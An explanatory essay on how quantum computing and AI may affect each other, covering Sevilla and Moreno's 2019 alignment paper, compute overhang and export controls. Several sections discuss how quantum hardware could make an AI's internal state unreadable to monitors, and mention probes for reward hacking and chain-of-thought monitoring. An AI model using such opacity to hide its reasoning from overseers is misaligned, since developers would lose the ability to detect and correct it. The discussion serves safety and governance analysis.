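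Simulating how a material changes over time is harder still, because after a sudden disturbance entanglement spreads through it and its state usually gets more complicated with every moment. The earlier estimate that a quantum computer could do a 100-year classical calculation in two hours was for a problem of this kind. If BPP and BQP differ, no classical method, including any that an AI might design, can efficiently simulate every quantum system. But this doesn't establish which systems are out of reach, and they may not be the ones that drug companies care about.

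The ammonia-making cluster was for years the standard example of a molecule that would need a quantum computer. In January 2026 Garnet Chan's group at Caltech reported that classical calculations, without a neural network, could estimate the energy of the usual simplified model to the accuracy chemists want. In 2023 Chan and other chemists had concluded that nobody had yet found evidence that quantum computers have an exponential advantage in finding molecules' lowest energies. A smaller advantage could still be valuable, but classical methods would have a better chance of catching up.

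### Does it matter which comes first?

AGI seems most likely to arrive before large quantum computers. It would then speed up some kinds of work on quantum computing more than others. The score in the Bitcoin competition fell by 86% within months because a computer could check each attempt in seconds. Making a new processor, cooling it and finding out why its qubits overheat all take much longer. If half of a ten-year project were physical work that AI couldn't shorten, the project would still take five years even if AI finished everything else instantly.

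An AGI might also make quantum computers less urgent. If it found good classical methods for most of the useful problems in chemistry, companies would have less reason to pay for quantum computers. Governments would probably still want them for code-breaking, unless AI found a classical way to do that too.

If large quantum computers came first, they would probably bring AGI forward only slightly. Sevilla and Moreno expect quantum computing to speed up known methods, not to give people new ideas about how to build AI. That could produce a compute overhang, a sudden surplus of computing power that makes it practical to use methods that previously needed too much computation. But nobody knows a quantum method that would provide this surplus for large neural networks. Better chips made from new materials would come too late if AGI arrived within a few years of the first useful quantum computer.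 Having quantum computers first would matter much more if classical AI stalled for a decade or two, because new materials would have time to reach factories and researchers would have time to experiment with quantum learning on real machines.

Large quantum computers may also never arrive. Error correction could remain too expensive, or quantum mechanics could turn out to fail for large systems, though no experiment suggests this. AI could also contribute by taking over so much of the profitable chemistry that investors stop funding quantum hardware before the hardware is good enough to do the rest. AI research would lose very little, because it doesn't use quantum computers now. Scientists would lose a way to calculate the behaviour of some strongly entangled materials, and an AGI would have to study those materials through laboratory experiments and classical approximations, as people do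 today.

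## What would quantum hardware change for AI safety and governance?

Quantum hardware would probably leave most AI safety research unchanged, even if advanced AI came to depend on it. It would mainly make a running system's internal state harder to inspect. Governments might find such AI easier to regulate, because few organisations can build or run a quantum computer.

Sevilla and Moreno disagreed about this, so they wrote a 2019 paper on whether alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, would still be useful if quantum computers became a core part of advanced AI. They concluded that it mostly would.

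### A faster black box

Sevilla and Moreno reduce quantum computing to three rules of thumb:

- Speedup: a quantum computer is at most exponentially faster than a classical one, and usually the gain is much smaller.
- Obfuscation: nobody can efficiently read the state of a quantum computer while it is working.
- Isolation: a quantum computer can't interact with the outside world without losing at least part of its superposition.

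Sevilla and Moreno say the first rule lets alignment researchers treat a quantum computer as a black box that gives the same answers as a classical computer, only sooner. Suppose someone proves that an agent with a certain goal will always let people switch it off. The proof is about the agent's goal, so it holds whether the agent runs on GPUs or qubits. If the agent stops letting people switch it off once it has exponentially more computing power, Sevilla and Moreno would say the design was never safe.

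That standard is too strict for much practical work. Developers often use a weaker AI model to monitor a stronger one, which may work only while the gap between the two is small. A sudden speedup for the stronger model could make the monitoring fail.

Sevilla and Moreno also argue from how research usually develops. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play chess, and in 1997 a machine beat the world champion. Quantum computing mostly helps with the later stage, when people already know what to calculate and need to do it faster. Alignment researchers haven't yet agreed on a formal statement of their problem, and Sevilla and Moreno knew of no case in which quantum computing had supplied the kind of insight needed to formalize a problem.

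When Sevilla summarised the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, the commenter Flodorner replied that knowing about quantum computing might still help people predict which kinds of AI will dominate, and so decide which safety research to prioritise. Sevilla agreed, but saw little point in pursuing the idea unless quantum computers were likely to arrive before transformative AI and become a core component of it.

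### Compute overhang

Sevilla and Moreno also mention compute overhang as a side concern. If computing suddenly became much cheaper, researchers could use methods they can't afford today before anyone had studied how the resulting systems behave. Sevilla gives the example of probabilistic graphical models, which date from the 1980s and represent how uncertain facts depend on one another. These models need a lot of random sampling, which quantum computers might speed up the way GPUs sped up neural networks.

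He expected an overhang to favour opaque systems because extra computing power helps blind search more than careful design. With a quadratic speedup, a million checks are enough to search roughly a trillion candidate designs. The chosen design might score very well without anyone knowing why. Someone who builds a system from principles they understand gains much less, because they spend most of their time thinking.

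This is plausible, but developers have already chosen opaque systems without quantum computers. Nobody sets the weights of a large neural network by hand. The quadratic speedup would also have to outweigh the time added by error correction. And a quantum search returns the design it finds as ordinary data, so researchers could study it with the same tools they use on any other network.

One reader of the paper thought it focused on the wrong speedup. He expected quantum annealing, a method for finding good solutions to optimization problems, to matter more than Grover's search, perhaps on problems of a few hundred to a few thousand bits. The reply was that annealing probably wouldn't give more than a quadratic speedup either.

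A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* said that practical quantum computers for AI would make a "hard takeoff" virtually certain. A hard takeoff is a very rapid jump from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable. He predicted one by 2040 if AI companies were routinely using quantum computers by 2030. Another participant objected that large quantum speedups exploit the structure of particular problems, and that the experiment under discussion was about modelling physical systems. The objection seems right, because an AI company could routinely use quantum computers for chemistry without training its models any faster.

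Sevilla seems to have become less interested in the possibility. In the introduction to his later series of posts, *Forecasting quantum computing*, he names code-breaking as the main application and says that current theory doesn't make machine learning look like a promising one.

### What overseers couldn't read

Safety methods that inspect a system's internal state would lose access to the quantum part. Sevilla considered this the biggest challenge quantum computing poses for alignment. An overseer can pause a program on a GPU, copy every number in its memory and resume it. On a quantum computer, the no-cloning theorem rules out copying the state, and measuring the qubits disrupts the calculation.

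The overseer could run the calculation repeatedly and measure it each time, but a full record of 60 qubits would take around 10¹⁸ runs. At a million runs a second, that is more than 36,000 years. Narrow questions take fewer runs. The swap test, for example, estimates how closely a state matches a chosen one, and reducing the error to 1% takes about 10,000 runs, regardless of the number of qubits. However, the overseer has to know which state to look for.

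The isolation rule probably doesn't make up for this. Contact with the outside world destroys superposition, but Sevilla and Moreno argue that an overseer probably can't use this to detect unauthorised contact efficiently, because checking whether the superposition is still there is itself a measurement. They also warn against thinking of a quantum computer as a natural containment box. It needs isolation to calculate properly, but that need doesn't keep information inside.

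If overseers had quantum computers and the AI did not, they could in principle run checks that would take the AI exponentially longer. Sevilla and Moreno considered this and didn't find it especially promising. Another forum commenter, remmelt, asked whether a quantum computer could predict what share of many near-identical AI agents would choose the same action, so that a regulator could step in before they exhausted a shared resource. Moreno thought this was possible but that running copies of the agents on GPUs would be simpler. The quantum version might reach the same precision with a few hundred steps instead of a few thousand samples.

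### An ordinary agent with a quantum tool

How much the loss matters depends on what the AI does with the quantum computer. Sevilla expected quantum code to run as separate subroutines that programmers call as a service. In that case, an AI agent designing a catalyst might send a quantum computer a description of a molecule and get back its energy. The agent's goals, plans and memory would stay on classical hardware.

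Developers could log everything that passed between an AI system and a quantum computer, because the request, the circuit and the answer are all ordinary data. The answer is short, since measuring 200 qubits gives only 200 bits, or 25 bytes, per run. Developers could also repeat the calculation from the logged circuit.

A quantum computer's answer can be readable but hard to check. Anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them, but a wrong molecular energy looks just like a right one, and people use a quantum computer for it because a classical computer can't calculate it quickly. This is mostly a problem of reliability rather than deception, since a fixed circuit for calculating energies can't form plans or conceal them.

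Circuits that learn from data are harder to verify, because nobody has specified what they should compute. *Opportunities and limitations of explaining quantum machine learning* (Gil-Fuster, Naujoks and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers know comparatively little about explaining such models, and proposes two methods. *Inherent interpretability provides inherent value in quantum machine learning* (Gili and Bradshaw, 2026) instead favours building models whose mathematical structure guarantees certain behaviour. The difficulty sometimes disappears after training, as with Zhao and colleagues' film-review classifier, which ends up as a small classical model that anyone can inspect.

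The serious case would be an agent that kept its memory and reasoning in qubits, as the agents in Perrier's papers do, because overseers would lose access to what they most want to see. But the agent couldn't freely copy or reread its own memory either, which gives developers a strong practical reason not to build it that way.

### Monitoring matters more now

The 2019 paper's account of safety research is more outdated than its account of quantum computing. Sevilla and Moreno thought most alignment work was about giving AI the right incentives, and that little of it depended on watching a running system and intervening. Developers now rely heavily on such monitoring. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), calls it "an increasingly critical part of AI safety" and says it is now common for one AI model to review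 another's actions and reasoning.

Some developers also inspect a model's internal states, the method that quantum hardware could disrupt most. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies are starting to use simple probes in some of their products. These probes look for patterns in a model's internal numbers. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is cheating to get a high score, though Goodfire sells tools of this kind. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets a more ambitious goal, informed oversight, in which overseers know everything the AI "knew" when it produced an answer. Anything the AI held only in a quantum state would be a gap in that knowledge.

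An AI that reasoned mainly in qubits would therefore be a bigger safety problem today than the 2019 paper suggests. A classical agent that used a quantum computer as a tool would not, because it would still write out its reasoning in ordinary language, which is currently the most informative signal for monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that the opportunity to do so may be fragile.

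The more immediate threats to monitoring come from classical AI and can arise on GPUs. Developers could switch to designs that reason in internal numbers instead of text, though the experts interviewed for UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant. AISI reported in December that many of the properties that make AI possible to monitor are already weakening, some faster than it expected.

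The black-box description is still fairly accurate. It needs a small amendment because Zhao and colleagues' result saves memory rather than time, but this is still a more efficient way to do a known task. Sevilla and Moreno called their work exploratory and said they could have missed important considerations. Sevilla's longer report, which also covers cryptography, biology and manufacturing, took him about 80 hours.

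### Who would control the machines?

Sevilla thought quantum hardware would be "relatively easy to track and regulate". Because it needs extreme physical conditions, he expected large companies to own the machines and everyone else to rent time on them. That is roughly what has happened. The University of Michigan's science-policy programme, STPP (2026), names seven major players and says the public can hardly use quantum computers except through centrally managed cloud services. A regulator who wanted to know who was running large quantum calculations would have only a few operators to ask.

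The same arrangement would concentrate power. If advanced AI needed quantum computers, their owners could decide who used it, at what price and for what purpose. Everyone else could use the computers through the cloud only as long as the owners allowed it.

Governments have already started to control quantum hardware. In September 2024, the United States introduced export controls on quantum computers above certain technical thresholds. Governments concentrate on components with few suppliers, many of them European, according to an analysis by the think tank IISS described in The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026).

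Researchers disagree about how well export controls on quantum hardware can work. The Regulatory Review's *Quantum Technology and Export Controls* (2025) summarises both sides. Anh Nguyen argues that quantum computing's dependence on specialised infrastructure makes it unusually easy to restrict. Alexandr Svetlicinii and Xueji Su argue that the industry is too young to have settled supply chains, which makes export controls less effective. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, gives the second view some support, noting that different kinds of quantum computer depend on different technologies. For example, restricting the refrigerators that cool superconducting qubits would do much less to slow the development of trapped-ion machines. Controls can also backfire. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, says they have sped up China's efforts to make its own refrigerators and other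 components.

Another objection is that outsiders can't see progress. The Quantum Insider's *The Quantum Cold War is Here* (2025), a guest opinion piece, points out that no satellite image can show how close a country is to breaking encryption. A large machine might be easy to find, but its size says little about its error rates or software. Better software, like the circuits from the Bitcoin competition, can greatly reduce the computing resources an attack needs on the same hardware, so limits based on the number of qubits could go out of date. The machines also may not stay large, since Diraq's silicon-based one is already small.

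Kop (2025), in *Towards an Atomic Agency for Quantum-AI*, proposes an international body to oversee the combination of quantum technology and AI. It would have little to build on, because cooperation between countries is still fragmented, according to SIPRI's *Military and Security Dimensions of Quantum Technologies* (2025). Such a body could restrain AGI only if AGI needed quantum hardware. Today, inspecting every quantum computer in the world would reveal almost nothing about how companies train their leading AI models.

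Quantum computers may need closer supervision because of AI, even if AI never depends on them. The review *Quantum computing and artificial intelligence* (2025) warns that AI agents that can plan and run experiments on quantum hardware reduce the expertise people need to use it. It recommends regulated access, human review, and a fast move to encryption that quantum computers can't break.
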